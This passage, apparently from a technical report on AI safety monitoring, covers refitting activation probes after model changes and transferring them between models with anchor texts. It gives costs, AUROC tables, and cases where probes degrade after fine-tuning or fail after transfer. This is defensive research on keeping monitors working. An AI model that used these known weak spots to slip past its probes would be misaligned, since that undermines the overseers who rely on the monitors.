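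Some services keep one base model in memory and apply a different adapter for each customer's fine-tune. Duan found that a separate adapter damages probes as much as one merged into the weights, so services should check probe thresholds for each adapter.

### What a refit costs

Fitting the new probe is usually a small part of the cost of replacing the old one. Suppose the 163,016 training transcripts of Hollinsworth and colleagues average 2,000 tokens (an invented figure). At the 14,000 tokens per second that Goodfire reached with Kimi K2 Thinking, one eight-GPU node could process them in about six and a half hours. Generating new answers takes longer per token, because decode is slower than prefill. If people have to judge the new answers, their time may well be the largest cost. At five minutes each, 2,000 answers would take about 167 hours to judge.

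Developers disagree about whether to store the activations. Kramár and colleagues save them to disk, which makes it much faster to try different probe designs. They train each probe with 1,000 passes over the data, and without stored activations they would have to run Gemini on the whole set for every pass. Storing activations also lets them train probes on a small machine and evaluate them on ordinary CPUs. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic recommend recomputing activations during training. Kramár and colleagues think they differ because Anthropic's probes read many layers and would need many times the storage of their single-layer probes. Recomputing makes most sense when the probe needs only a few passes over the data.

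After a model change, the old model's activations can't be used to train a new probe, but they are worth keeping for a while because realignment needs activations from both models.

Training probes on long prompts is far more expensive. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the memory of Google's AI chips, even on large clusters, so Kramár and colleagues had to build a system that continually moves data in and out. This overhead accounts for the 22-fold training cost mentioned earlier. The resulting attention probe had a weighted error of 2.38%, while a design found by AlphaEvolve reached 2.53% after training on short prompts alone. An operator incurs the training cost again with every new model, so a design that handles long prompts without training on them is probably the better choice.

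Trying many random seeds brings a modest gain. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design with 100 seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data. This reduced test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with a typical seed, but the median reduction was only 0.3, and for one design the chosen seed was slightly worse than typical. Switching from the mean linear probe to the best design reduced the error by 3.9 points. For many designs, the seed that did best on the test data was much better than the one they had chosen, so a more realistic validation set might help more than additional seeds.

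A refit can also produce a better probe than the one it replaces. In all eight of Tsatsos's comparisons, a probe trained on the successor had a higher AUROC than the original probe had on the base model. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that probes for true statements made fewer errors on post-trained versions of OLMo-3 than on the base version, regardless of the number of training labels.

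A few new labels may be enough, since McKenzie and colleagues improved their probe with as few as 32 examples. They were adapting the probe to new data while the language model stayed the same, so their result doesn't show that 32 would be enough after a model change. It does suggest rerunning the old training set through the new model and adding a small number of new examples.

### Probes that can move between models

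Bakker and Louizos avoid most of the refit by describing activations in a way that different models share. The method uses a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. The operator runs every anchor through a model once and stores the activations. To describe a new text, the software joins the activations from all layers into one long vector g and measures its angle to each anchor's vector a_i:

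angle_i = arccos( g·a_i / (|g| |a_i|) ).

With 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 angles, one per anchor, regardless of the model's width or depth. The operator trains the probe on these lists. The method depends on the same texts being similar to each other in different models. For example, a request for a phishing email should be closer to an anchor about fraud than to one about cooking in any competent model. To move the probe to another model, the operator runs the anchors through that model and needs no new labels.

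The table gives AUROC for probes trained on the model they monitor and for anchor probes transferred from another model. When several source models were available, the researchers picked the one whose probe transferred best to the other source models.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchor probe, same model | Anchor probe, moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to a science question (SciQ) | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
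| Correct answer to a misleading question (TruthfulQA) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe answer (BeaverTails) | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe answer (Toxic-chat) | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a maths solution will turn out correct | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

A probe moved from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to a 70-billion-parameter one had an AUROC of 0.948 on multiple-choice knowledge questions from another dataset, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the large model. A developer could therefore do much of the probe development on a small model. Moving a probe from the large model to the small one failed, and moves to weak models often failed too. The low TruthfulQA figure comes mainly from Llama-3.2-3B, the least accurate model on that dataset.

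Some failures would be hard to predict. The moved maths probe scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, close to chance, even though a probe trained on that model reached about 0.785. On BeaverTails, the moved probe averaged 0.575 on the same model, with a wide margin of error because so few of the model's answers were unsafe. An operator needs some labelled examples from the new model to check whether the moved probe works, which reduces the saving.

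Bakker and Louizos also tested model updates directly by training probes on XSTest for two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, then quantising the models or fine-tuning them on refusals with LoRA and QLoRA. Anchor probes that used all layers degraded less than ordinary probes or single-layer anchor probes. According to Shire and Kim, the ordinary probes in this experiment lost an average of 5 to 10 AUROC points out of 100 after LoRA. The test covered one model family and one small dataset, and the fine-tunes used only 256 or 512 examples.

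These results are mostly AUROC figures, which is the larger limitation for a live cascade. Recall at a 10% false positive rate fell further than AUROC did after a probe was moved, and a screening probe usually has to work at a false positive rate of 5% or less. The operator would also have to set the threshold again, because the method doesn't ensure that scores stay at the same level.

Anchor probes also need more computation. With 600 anchors, comparing one token's activations at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B takes about 157 million operations, roughly 1% of the model's own computation for that token and 19,000 times as much as a linear probe on one layer. That is acceptable for a probe that takes one reading per prompt, but heavy for one that scores every token. A moved probe might be most useful as a stopgap, screening a new model from its first day while the developer collects labels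 to train an ordinary probe.
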